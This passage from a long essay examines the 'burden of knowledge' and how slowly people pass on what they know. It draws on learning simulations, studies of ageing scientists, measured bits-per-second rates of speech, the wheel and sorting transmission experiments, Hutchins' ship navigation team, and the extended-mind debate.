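Mesoudi's exact formula matters less than his assumption that the loss keeps increasing as knowledge grows. Any such loss eventually catches up with a fixed gain, but there is no ceiling on knowledge if the loss levels off early enough. The model also does not reproduce the accelerating growth in the history of science. Mesoudi cites the historian Derek de Solla Price, who found that the number of published papers in a field typically doubles every 10 to 15 years. At that rate, the literature grows at least sixfold during a 40-year career.

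### A lifetime's budget of effort

Mesoudi's second model is a computer simulation in which people learn separate discoveries instead of a single quantity of skill. The discoveries come in a fixed order, and nobody can learn the third without the second. At each level there are 100 possible solutions, of which about half are useless and a few are very good. Everyone has the same lifetime budget of effort, λ. Newcomers first copy what the previous generation knew, at a cost of *c*ₛ per item. They spend whatever effort they have left on trying to discover the next item, at a cost of *c*ᵢ per attempt, which is higher. As knowledge builds up, each generation has less effort left for discovery. The number of items that people can accumulate is limited to:

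*s*ₘₐₓ = (λ − *c*ᵢ) / *c*ₛ

In one of Mesoudi's simulations, each person had a lifetime budget of 1,000 units of effort. An attempt at discovery took 10 units and copying an item took 5, which gives a limit of 198 items. Learning them all uses 990 units and leaves 10, enough for a single attempt at something new. Doubling the budget raises the limit to 398, and halving the effort needed to copy an item raises it to 396. Halving the effort needed for discovery raises it only to 199, because at the limit people spend nearly their whole lives learning.

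Adding people helps only up to a point. If newcomers can pick the best solution at each level from anyone in the previous generation, the benefit runs out at about 100 people. If they copy everything that the single most successful person knew, it runs out at about 1,000. At that size, somebody has almost always found the best solution already, and an extra person doesn't give anyone else more time. Newcomers who copy one successful person also pick up that person's bad ideas along with the good ones. Mesoudi mentions Newton's alchemy as an example of what admirers might have copied.

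The simulation assumes that learners must learn discoveries in roughly the order in which people made them. Mesoudi tested this assumption in mathematics by comparing the date of each discovery with the age at which British students learn it. Students learn arithmetic, which Babylonian scholars knew by about 2000 BC, at ages 5 to 7. They learn algebra at 11 to 14 and the calculus of the late 1600s at 16 to 18. They learn measure theory, which dates from around 1900, during a master's degree, at 22 or later. A smooth curve fits the dates and ages closely (R² = 0.97).

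Mesoudi adds that British master's students learn nothing that mathematicians discovered after about 1900. This is too strong, since many undergraduates study topology, most of which is newer than that. His claim about the order in which students learn mathematics is more convincing, because nobody could follow calculus without algebra. But mathematics is probably the most favourable case for his argument. A biologist, for example, can learn about DNA without first learning earlier theories of heredity.

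Mesoudi acknowledges a more serious limitation: his simulation has only one line of discoveries, so nobody in it can specialise as Jones's inventors do. He also thinks that combining ideas from different lines is a major source of new ideas. His formula therefore limits what one person can know at the frontier of one subject, and a society with many subjects can know far more. But specialists still have to find and understand one another, and neither Mesoudi nor Jones included the time and effort this takes.

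### Lightening the load

Kant left open whether better teaching could keep up with the growth of knowledge, but there are good reasons to think it sometimes does. Arabic numerals are better than Roman numerals and easier to learn, and students no longer have to learn the Babylonian system of counting in sixties. Jones accepts that a scientific revolution might simplify a whole field and that education might improve faster than knowledge grows, although he suspects that human physiology limits how fast people can learn.

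Mesoudi tried this in his simulation by letting the costs of learning and discovery fall as knowledge accumulated. Knowledge grew slowly at first, then very fast, and then levelled off, much like the S-shaped curve Price had predicted for science. It levelled off only because Mesoudi did not let the cost of an item fall below one unit. Without that minimum, he says, knowledge would have grown without limit. Some minimum seems safe to assume for people, since everyone needs at least a little time to learn anything.

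Laureates finished their degrees later as the twentieth century went on, despite any improvements in teaching. If they stayed in training longer because they had more to learn, this is some evidence that the amount to learn grew faster than teaching improved.

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about the economics of progress, doubts this. In *Against the Burden of Knowledge* (2024), he argues first that new knowledge often replaces the old. By the fifteenth century, improving Ptolemy's Earth-centred model of the heavens took a lifetime of study. Copernicus then put the Sun at the centre, and astronomers could improve his model without most of what they had known about Ptolemy's. Tabarrok thinks there are thousands of similar cases, including the change from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's.

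A reader commenting on the essay points out that schools still teach Newton's mechanics, which is a very good approximation in ordinary conditions, and that anyone who wants to replace a theory must first master it to explain why the new one is better. So a revolution can save later students a great deal of work, but the person who starts it still has to learn the old theory. Ptolemy's astronomy also looks like an unusual case, because much of science grows by adding species, particles and chemical reactions to what people already know, and no new theory will make those go away.

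Tabarrok's second argument is that people can use tools without knowing how to make them. A software entrepreneur can buy a laptop without learning how chips are made, and biologists use electron microscopes that they could never build. This is a good argument against any simple count of what a scientist has to know. Somebody still has to learn to make the microscope, but that training takes no time out of the biologist's career. AI systems that work at the research frontier may further reduce what researchers have to learn. Jones's measure of depth doesn't distinguish between knowledge that an inventor has to understand and knowledge that is built into tools the inventor can buy.

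Finally, Tabarrok argues that decaying institutions would explain the same evidence. If grant committees favour established researchers and universities keep adding hurdles for new ones, scientists will start later even if they have no more to learn. Some of the evidence fits this. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) reports that the age at which American researchers get their first grant from the National Institutes of Health has risen significantly since the early 1970s. That age depends on what funders want as well as on how long people need to train.

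But the decay of universities is a poor explanation for the rise in inventors' team size and age at first patent, because Jones found both trends under every type of patent owner, including companies and governments. It also wouldn't explain why, among patents from the same year, those that build on more earlier work have bigger teams. The burden on inventors seems real, even if institutions have added to it in academic science.

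Tabarrok has better grounds for doubting that the burden explains much of the slowdown in innovation. Spending on research has grown fast for a century while the growth rate of productivity has hardly changed. The burden of knowledge would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of easy discoveries or regulations that keep new ideas off the market. In Jones's equation for economic growth, the burden has much the same effect as a shortage of easy discoveries, so economists can't use growth figures to tell the two apart. Jones showed only that the burden could account for the pattern.

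### What scientists do with extra years

A longer working life would seem to be a remedy if people used their later years as productively as their earlier ones. Mesoudi and Kant both assumed they would. In Mesoudi's simulation, doubling everyone's budget of effort roughly doubles what they can know. Kant expected one long-lived scholar to get further than a chain of short-lived ones.

Scientists have been working longer. In *Age and the Impact of Innovations*, Clancy looks at the ages of employed American scientists and engineers with doctorates between 1993 and 2019. The share aged 40 to 55 fell from about half to just under 40%, mostly because the share of older scientists grew. Among those aged 55 to 75, the share over 65 more than doubled, to 27%.

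Mental decline is probably not the main problem with longer careers. *The combined effects of age and seniority on research performance of full professors* (2018) says that ageing reduces attention, word fluency and other abilities that researchers need, but that this should have very little effect on their work, since most retire before it matters. Publication counts are also hard to interpret. One Norwegian study, summarised in *Academic vs. Biological Age in Research on Academic Careers* (2021), found that output peaked between 45 and 49, but a later one suggested that the decline after the peak may reflect differences between generations rather than age.

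In May 2026, Cui, Lin, Wu and Evans published a much larger study in *Science* of the kind of work scientists do as well as the amount. They followed 12.5 million scientists who had published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020, according to Steimer's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (2026). They counted a scientist's age from the first publication, so even the youngest had already done much of their training.

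They distinguished two kinds of creativity. A paper is novel in their sense if it draws on areas of research that nobody had connected before. It is disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the older work it was based on, as if it had made that work unnecessary. To measure disruption, they sorted later papers into those that cite only the paper in question (*i*), those that cite both it and its references (*j*), and those that cite only its references (*k*). The disruption index is:

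*D* = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ)

It ranges from 1, when everyone cites the paper alone, to −1, when everyone cites it together with its sources.

As scientists got older, their papers became more novel and less disruptive. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of writing a paper among the most disruptive 10% fell sharply with career age in every field. Wu, one of the senior researchers, told Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, that older people recombine things because they know more. He also thinks newcomers benefit from being less attached to existing knowledge. Gopnik draws a similar contrast between children and adults.

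Scientists also stay attached to what they read when they were young. The paper that a scientist cites most often over a career typically came out two years before the scientist's own first paper. An earlier study with a different sample, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), found that the average age of the work scientists cite rose from eight years to twelve over a 40-year career. It rose faster for those who had an early success and more slowly for those who worked with younger colleagues, moved to a new institution or took up new topics. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) suggests that new topics may have this effect because people who keep entering unfamiliar fields become less attached to the literature of their training.

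There is serious doubt about whether these citation patterns show a decline in originality. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can score well with only three later papers to count. If two cite it without its references and one cites it with them, *D* is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, but that does not make the paper revolutionary. They also checked the *Science* study's claim that countries with younger scientists, such as China and India, produce more disruptive work. In the same data, the most disruptive countries were Iraq and Nigeria, where more than about 56% of papers had a positive score. China's scientists were about as young as those in Iraq and Nigeria, but China ranked 66th, with 26.9%.

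Comparing the same scientists at different ages avoids some of the problems of comparing countries, but it still relies on the index. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) suggests that earlier findings based on the index may have little to do with the ability to produce foundational research.

The *Science* study also examined whether longer careers cause these changes. It found that after 1994, when American universities lost the right to make professors retire at 70, American papers began to cite older work than British papers did. Larrègue and Gingras reply that the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, and amounted to about 0.3 years. In a better database, the average age of cited work from 1995 to 2024 was 10.0 years in the United States and 9.9 in Britain. The average had been rising in both countries since long before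 1994, so these figures show no clear effect from the change in the law.

There is fairly good evidence that scientists become attached to older work, but only weak evidence that they become less original. A study that Cui and colleagues cite provides better evidence about the effect of long careers. Researchers compared nearly 500 star life scientists who died early with similar scientists who went on working, and found more innovation in the subfields of those who had died. This suggests that an eminent scientist can hold other people back, a drawback that Kant and Mesoudi left out, though it doesn't show that the stars themselves had run out of ideas. If Kant's scholar had gone on working for several generations, the sciences would have saved a great deal of training, but newcomers might have found it much harder to get others to consider ideas that were not his.

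## How slowly knowledge passes from one person to another

The newcomers in Mesoudi's simulation run out of time because every item they copy takes effort. Real people can't yet receive knowledge without effort either. They still pass on a great deal, so it matters how slowly they do it and whether telling or learning causes the delay.

### Why one brain's learning does not fit another

On the usual view, a memory is a network of neurons whose connections have grown stronger through use. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, contrasts this with an ordinary computer, whose memory addresses are interchangeable. Engineers can duplicate an AI model by copying each number into the same position in the new model, but two brains have no such matching positions. Even if someone could record the strength of every connection in a violinist's brain, nobody would know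 which connections in another person's brain should have those strengths.

AI models trained separately from different starting points have much the same problem, because numbers taken from one are generally useless in another. Copying a model produces a second whole model, and the human equivalent would be a second whole brain, with no room for what the recipient already knew.

Cook doubts that connections between neurons store lasting memories. In the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, most of the tiny spines where neurons connect last only about two weeks, while memories can last a lifetime. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid an odour still avoid it as adults, even though the relevant connections break down during metamorphosis. Cook speculates that neurons keep memories in the pattern of genes they have switched on. If Cook is right, a memory would still be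 in particular cells of one brain.

Skills also depend on the body. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, imagines engineers transferring a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would be useful only if it suited the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and past practice. Jiang thinks that stimulating the brain might speed up practice but could not replace it. Jiang leaves open the separate question of whether anyone will ever write facts directly into a brain, so the premise describes people as they are now and is not a law of nature.

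### How fast people talk

What one person has learned must therefore be turned into words or actions, and someone else must learn it again from those. The best measurements of the talking come from Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*. They recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading short texts aloud, cut out the pauses and counted syllables per second. Then they used large collections of written text to estimate how much information a syllable carries in each language:

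information per syllable = −Σ p(*x*, *y*) log₂ [p(*x*, *y*) / p(*x*)]

Here p(*x*, *y*) is how often syllable *y* follows syllable *x* within a word, and p(*x*) is how often *x* occurs. The answer is in bits. One bit distinguishes between two equally likely possibilities, so a syllable carrying 5 bits distinguishes among 32, and one carrying 8 bits distinguishes among 256.

A syllable carries 4.8 bits of information in Basque and 8.0 in Vietnamese. But people speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less, and the two differences largely cancel out. The resulting rate averaged 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about 5. Coupé and colleagues suggest that a language with dense syllables and fast speech would overload people, while one with sparse syllables and slow speech would make them hold long stretches of talk in memory.

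The figure of 39 bits per second is probably too high an estimate of what a listener learns from speech. The formula uses only the previous syllable in the same word, but a listener can use the whole conversation to guess what is coming, and a word already guessed conveys nothing new. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, allow for more of this predictability by counting about one bit per letter of English. At 160 words a minute, a comfortable pace for a lecture, listeners would then receive about 13 bits per second.

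The figure of one bit per letter depends on who is guessing. *Information Theory and Language* describes an experiment in which 683 people tried to guess the next character of English texts. Their guesses implied about 1.4 bits per character, or 1.22 when the researchers used only the best trials. Neural language models brought the figure down to just above 1. The same text carries less information for a better guesser, so speech has no single true information rate.

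### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that talking is slow because the whole person is slow, not just the mouth. If the mouth were the only limit, a direct link between brains would help a great deal. Zheng and Meister collected measurements of many human activities and counted only the differences that matter to the task. A typist who copies 120 words a minute strikes ten keys a second, which comes to 10 bits per second. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

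A person solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded memorises the cube first and turns it afterwards, so the two stages can be timed separately. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One champion did this in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Blindfolded solvers spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it, so slow hands do not seem to limit them.

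| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The highest of these figures is ten times the lowest, so "10 bits per second" is only a rough order of magnitude. It is still far below the 1.6 billion bits per second that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit. Zheng and Meister have no explanation for the gap.

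Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" (Zheng and Meister, 2024) left out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He said that including them would give a vastly higher rate of information flow, but he found the paper's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. His criticism matters more for teaching a craft than for teaching history, because so much of a craft consists of movements that people don't consciously control.

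Jiang points out that the rate counts only the choices a speaker makes, and that a few words can have a large effect on someone who shares the speaker's language, surroundings and past conversations. A surgeon who says "clamp" conveys very few bits, but the nurse knows from years of training which instrument to pass and how to pass it.

Zheng and Meister predict that a person with a brain implant would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve just as well. Jiang is more cautious, because the people measured were all using ordinary bodies, so the measurements cannot rule out faster thought inside. Existing implants do not settle the question. One that decodes the handwriting a paralysed person intends to produce reaches 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. But it is doubtful that a faster connection would help much, because memory champions take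 in fewer than 20 bits per second even though they can look at the cards or digits as fast as they like.

### How much a person keeps

People also forget most of what they hear. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that long-term memory holds around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. He based his estimates on how fast people take in and lose information, and on how much they must remember to perform as they do. According to Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, one of his methods converted people's accuracy at recognising pictures they had seen before into bits. They add that another researcher published a detailed critique, to which Landauer replied.

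Mollica and Piantadosi made a similar rough estimate for knowledge of a language. For each part of it, they asked how uncertain a learner would be beforehand and how much of that uncertainty an adult speaker has lost. Their best guess for English was about 12.5 million bits:

| What the speaker has learned | Bits |
|---|---|
| The sounds of the language | 750 |
| The forms of 40,000 words and idioms | 400,000 |
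| What they mean | 12,000,000 |
| How common they are | 80,000 |
| Grammar | about 700 |

The total depends almost entirely on the figure for meaning, which is also the least certain. That figure is based on the assumptions that a meaning has 300 dimensions and that a learner needs one bit per dimension. Other assumptions gave totals between 0.8 million and 41 million bits.

Spread over 18 years, 12.5 million bits is about 1,900 a day. A person speaking at 39 bits per second conveys that much in 49 seconds. Children hear far more speech than that, and much of it, such as talk about dinner or shoes, adds nothing to their knowledge of English. Still, the comparison suggests that speech reaches a child much faster than the child can turn it into lasting knowledge of the language, and that talking faster would not make the child fluent sooner.

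Estimates based on the brain's physical structure are much larger. Zheng and Meister multiply about 10¹⁴ connections by 5 bits each and get roughly 50 terabytes, 400,000 times Landauer's figure. But they think people could never fill this space. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping or forgetting, would end up with less than 4 gigabytes.

The four-gigabyte limit assumes that unconscious learning adds almost nothing. The main example given to support this is kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual systems adapted to a narrower range of angles, a change of about 2 bits. This is weak evidence for a claim about everything people learn without noticing. The limit may be fair for the facts someone could learn, but it is much less convincing for skills.

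### Twelve years of school and eighty seconds

If a child goes to school for 1,000 hours a year for 12 years, and a teacher talks the whole time at 39 bits per second, the child hears about 1.7 billion bits, or 210 megabytes, over 43.2 million seconds. Reading for the same number of hours at 45 bits per second would bring the total to about 240 megabytes.

An AI model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, fills a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 100 gigabits per second can send it in 80 seconds. A teacher speaking at 39 bits per second would have to talk without a break for 6,500 years to convey that many bits.

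But bits of speech measure how hard the next syllable is to predict, while bits of weights measure how much space a file takes up. A file containing a trillion zeros also fills a terabyte. Engineers can often store weights less precisely with little effect on what the model can do, so the size of the file overstates what the model has learned. In speech, random syllables carry more bits than a good lecture of the same length, and the same lecture may teach a prepared student a great deal and everyone else nothing. It would therefore mean very little to say that a model passes on 5,000 times as much as a school does.

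The difference in speed is too large to depend on these details. If only a thousandth of the terabyte were worth having, a teacher would still need 57 years of school to say it. Griffiths's upper limit of a million hours of experience, filled with nothing but speech, would come to about 17.5 gigabytes, less than a fiftieth of the file. (Those million hours would hold about 9 billion words, a small fraction of GPT-3's training data.)

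More importantly, after 80 seconds the second machine can do everything the first can, whereas after 12 years the pupil has heard a selection of what the teachers know, has had to work to understand it, and remembers part of it. Books and broadcasts let one person reach millions, but each recipient must still do the learning separately.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell, and he used the term "tacit knowledge" for what they cannot tell. Riding a bicycle is a standard example. Jiang describes how learners wobble, feel the wobble and correct it repeatedly until they can coordinate their eyes, inner ear and posture with the bicycle. A parent can run alongside and shout advice, but the child has to make the corrections.

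Some skills are partly tacit. A booklet on solving a Rubik's cube lists the sequences of turns, but the grip, finger movements and sense of touch that make a solver fast come only with practice.

Tacit knowledge is therefore easier to lose than written knowledge. A mathematical proof can lie in a library for a century until someone reads and understands it. If the last person who can do a certain kind of weaving dies without having worked beside an apprentice, the cloth may survive, but others will have to work out again how to make it.

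Some tacit knowledge can be made explicit. A coach may find words for something that players had only felt, and a slow-motion film can reveal a movement that nobody had been able to describe. But this takes work for each skill, and the learner still has to practise afterwards. The published rates in bits per second do not cover this kind of teaching, because they leave out the unconscious control of movement that Sauerbrei mentioned.

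### What slow communication does to language and teaching

Griffiths suggests that the limits on communication have also shaped human intelligence. One of his examples is that language is compositional, meaning that people build the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its parts.

Suppose a language has to name 100 objects, one for each combination of ten shapes and ten colours. If every object has its own unrelated name, a child who hears only 40 of the names can't work out the other 60, and they are lost unless someone else has learned them. If the language is compositional, with ten words for shapes and ten for colours, a child who hears 40 phrases will very probably meet all twenty words and can then name all 100 objects. A language of unrelated names therefore changes whenever a new generation learns it from too few examples, while a compositional one stays almost the same. Over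 many generations, languages would become more compositional even if nobody intended it.

Researchers study this process with iterated learning, in which each person learns from what the previous person produced. *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* attributes some of the structure of language to short memory. The sound of a syllable fades from memory within a tenth of a second, and people can hold only four to seven unrelated items in order. Listeners cope by grouping sounds into words, and words into larger units, as fast as they hear them. Sequences made of familiar, reusable parts are easier to group, so they are more likely to be passed on.

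*Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* argues more generally that a language takes more data to learn when later words depend heavily on much earlier ones, so learners who are bad at tracking such connections will favour languages with fewer of them. The paper accepts that other pressures also shape language. The estimates by Mollica and Piantadosi are consistent with this argument. If grammar really takes only about 700 bits, the part of a language that lets people say new things is very easy to pass on, and nearly all the effort goes into vocabulary.

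Griffiths's other example is teaching, which makes the most of the few examples a learner has time for. Suppose a fruit is safe to eat above a certain size, and a learner wants to find that size to within 1% of the range. A learner who comes across fruit at random, and finds out each time whether it is safe, will need about 200. One who can choose which fruit to test will need seven, by halving the range each time. A teacher who knows the answer needs to show only two, one just above that size and one just below it. The learner must trust that the teacher chose them for that reason, since two fruits found by chance would prove very little.

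Inexact copying may have another benefit. In Henrich's model, skill rises only because some copying errors happen to be improvements, so perfect copying would stop progress as well as loss. The model leaves out deliberate improvements, which people could make just as well after copying perfectly. Still, the model gives one reason not to count everything that teaching fails to pass on as a loss.

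## What it means to leave thinking to culture

When a teacher shows a learner two well-chosen fruits, the learner finds out which sizes are safe without testing any. People leave work to others like this all the time, but the kind of work varies. A nurse who reads a dose off a table uses an answer that other people worked out long ago. A pupil who does long division uses a method that was also worked out long ago, but still has to do the sum. A patient who asks a surgeon whether to operate relies on a living expert to do new thinking about the case.

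### Stored answers

A tool can also be a stored answer, since an archer can use a good bow without knowing why it is good. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Mesoudi and colleagues tested whether people can even improve a device without understanding it better. Their device was a wheel that rolls down a one-metre track. Each of its four spokes carries a weight that can sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 arrangements. The wheel speeds up more easily if the weights are close to the axle, and it starts faster if they are off balance in the right direction.

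French university students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student made five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

On their final attempts, the first students in the chains built wheels that averaged 123.6 metres per hour, and the fifth students' wheels averaged 145.7. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains closed more than 70% of the gap. But the fifth students were no better at making predictions. They got an average of 4.5 out of ten right, compared with 4.6 for the first students. Guessing would have given about 3.3, because students could also answer that there was no difference.

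In another 14 chains, students could also write a theory for the next person. According to ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing* (2019), this brought no systematic improvement in understanding either. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that covered both the distance of the weights from the axle and the balance of the wheel. Those who received a theory about distance alone mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they had little chance to see how an unbalanced wheel performed. They did better on questions about distance and worse on questions about balance.

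Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved in the study, objected in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that imperfect understanding is still understanding. The students did not move the weights at random, and they avoided changes that would obviously slow the wheel.

A later experiment with 900 people separated reasoning from copying. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex gave some chains of participants a simulated wheel and others four sliders that earned the same amounts as the wheel's weights, with no mention of a wheel. For the remaining chains, they shuffled the payoffs, so that the result of one arrangement didn't help predict the result of any other.

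Even in the shuffled chains, earnings per attempt rose by about a penny with each generation, out of a maximum of 40 pence. People in these chains improved by keeping arrangements that happened to pay well, since reasoning about the sliders could not have helped them.

People who had a pattern to find earned more, by about 11 pence per attempt in one version of the task. Part of this gain was luck, because people tend to start with symmetrical arrangements, which happen to suit the wheel. In a version without this advantage, the difference was about 4 pence and arose mostly in the first three generations. Seeing a wheel instead of sliders made no difference to earnings. Rough reasoning therefore seems most useful early, when improvements are large and obvious.

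Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, dispute the claim that the students' understanding did not improve. They repeated the wheel experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. The written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the test with ten pairs of wheels were not related to the quality of the theories or the speed of the wheels. They concluded that the test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels, when they had practised building them. This is a good reason to doubt that the flat scores in the original experiment measured understanding, but it does not affect the result with shuffled payoffs, where there was nothing to understand.

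*Cultural evolution* (2021), a comment in *Current Biology*, describes a study of what Hadza hunters know about the mechanics of their bows. The study's results suggest that people can develop sophisticated technology without fully understanding it.

So people who use a stored answer get the result without the thinking behind it, and sometimes little thinking went into it. The argument's fourth premise, that other people did most of the thinking a person relies on, should therefore also include their trial and error.

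A person who knows what to do but not why is worse off when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the example of people who prepare manioc, a root crop, without knowing why the steps work. The steps work as long as the situation stays the same, but if the usual materials run out, someone who knows what each step is for has a much better chance of finding a substitute.

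### Stored methods

A stored method leaves more for its user to do. To divide 332,079 by 957, a pupil works out how many times 957 goes into 3,320, writes down 3, subtracts 2,871 and brings down the next digit. Two more rounds give 4 and 7 with no remainder, so the answer is 347. The pupil didn't invent the numerals or the procedure, and may not know why it works, but has to do all the estimating, multiplying and subtracting.

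A dosing table is useful only for the doses in it, whereas long division works even for numbers that nobody has divided before. Culture gives pupils a method that earlier people worked out, but pupils still have to think through each new division themselves.

But the pupil must first learn the method, and the best methods can be the hardest to learn. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, including Griffiths, studied this with 3,450 people in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022). Each participant saw six pictures with a hidden correct order and could compare two at a time. If the two were in the wrong order, they swapped places. People earned more if they needed fewer comparisons.

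The researchers set up 20 populations of 12 generations each. The first generation worked alone, and each later one learned from the one before it. In ten populations, learners could see how well earlier participants had done and choose up to three of them to learn from. In the other ten, they could not see the scores.

Two methods already known to computer scientists became common. In selection sort, a person compares the first place with each of the others, then the second place with each later one, and so on. This always takes 15 comparisons. In gnome sort, a person compares neighbours while working along the row. If two pictures swap, the person follows the one that moved left until it stops swapping, then goes back to where the detour began. This takes five comparisons if the row is already in order, 15 in the worst case, and about 11 on average if every starting order is equally likely.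 But gnome sort is harder to describe and learn, because the next comparison depends on the last result and the person must remember where to go back to.

Only 20 of the 150 people in the first generation used gnome sort. The easier selection sort came to dominate nine of the ten populations in which learners could not see the scores. Gnome sort dominated eight of the ten in which they could.

| | Average score (maximum 1) |
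|---|---|
| First generation, working alone | 0.33 |
| Last four generations, scores hidden | 0.43 |
| Last four generations, scores visible | 0.51 |

Extra practice was only a partial substitute for choosing a good teacher. In a follow-up, people worked alone for 52 trials, the same number that four generations had in total. They did better than the learners who could not see scores but worse than those who could.

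This experiment supports Griffiths's idea that a chain of short-lived learners can do well by choosing whom to learn from. His mathematical sketch assumed that learners copy exactly, but about 65% of those who learned from a high scorer failed to become high scorers themselves. Gnome sort still survived because so many people chose to learn from those who used it. The sketch also assumed that learners can tell who has done well. That was true here only because the researchers displayed the scores, and people outside a laboratory often have to guess.

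### Living experts

Someone who has not learned a method can rely on a person who has. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) studied how this works among a ship's crew. In November 1980 he spent most of a day on the navigation bridge of a US Navy ship as it came in from the Pacific to Seattle.

Near land, the navigation team had to work out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on either side of the ship looked at landmarks through a sighting device and read off the direction of each. They reported these bearings over an intercom to a recorder, who wrote them in a log and repeated them aloud. A plotter then drew a line on the chart for each landmark, and the ship was where the lines crossed.

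On a ship's navigation team, the sailor who takes a bearing does not need to know how to plot it, and the plotter does not need to see the landmark. Both also rely on the surveyors who mapped the coast, whose work is stored in the chart. Hutchins argues that such a team has cognitive properties that differ from those of its members. This claim depends on his treating cognition as computation, in which a system creates, changes and passes on representations. By that definition, a bearing that travels from a sailor's eye to a log and then to a chart is part of one process of thought.

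On the ship's bridge, people leave thinking to others as well as use its results. The plotter depends on a sailor to judge at that moment whether the sight is on the right landmark, but receives only a number and doesn't see how the sailor made that judgment.

People tend to overestimate how well they understand things that others have designed. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work and rated their understanding again. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that the second ratings were lower. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

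People may overestimate their own knowledge because they confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives another possible reason, that people believe they know whatever they could easily look up. In either case, asking people how much they could do without help from others is a poor way to find out.

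### Otto's notebook

So far, leaving thinking to culture has meant leaving it to something outside one's own mind. Clark and Chalmers argue in *The extended mind* (1998) that part of a person's mind can be outside the body. They imagine Inga, who wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because his notebook does the same job as her memory.

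Clark and Chalmers make a similar argument about processes. Players of the computer game Tetris must fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape, people would call that thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently. The philosopher Brie Gertler considers the argument about beliefs more contentious than the one about processes.

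Clark and Chalmers list four conditions for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind, and not every book on a shelf meets them. Otto consults the notebook whenever it is relevant, can easily get at the information in it, trusts that information automatically, and consciously accepted it at some time in the past. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether belief requires the fourth condition.

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, reply that Otto's notebook is a tool. The words in it refer to a street only because people have agreed on what such marks mean, whereas Inga's memory has its meaning without any agreement. They call this second kind of meaning "non-derived content" and think that every cognitive process must involve some. Unlike Inga, Otto also has to find the page and read it. They accept that thinking could have turned out to happen outside the head, just as some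 spiders digest prey outside their own bodies by injecting it with enzymes, but they believe the evidence shows that it did not.

Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that Adams and Aizawa's objections do not undermine the argument for the extended mind. He challenged their condition about non-derived content with the example of a person who solves a problem by picturing overlapping circles that stand for sets. The circles get their meaning from convention, yet picturing them is surely thinking. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa respond that convention explains what circles on paper mean, but not how an image in somebody's head comes to mean the same thing. They also accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is mistakenly inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are closely connected. The nerve that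 makes a muscle contract, for instance, is closely connected to the muscle but is not part of it.

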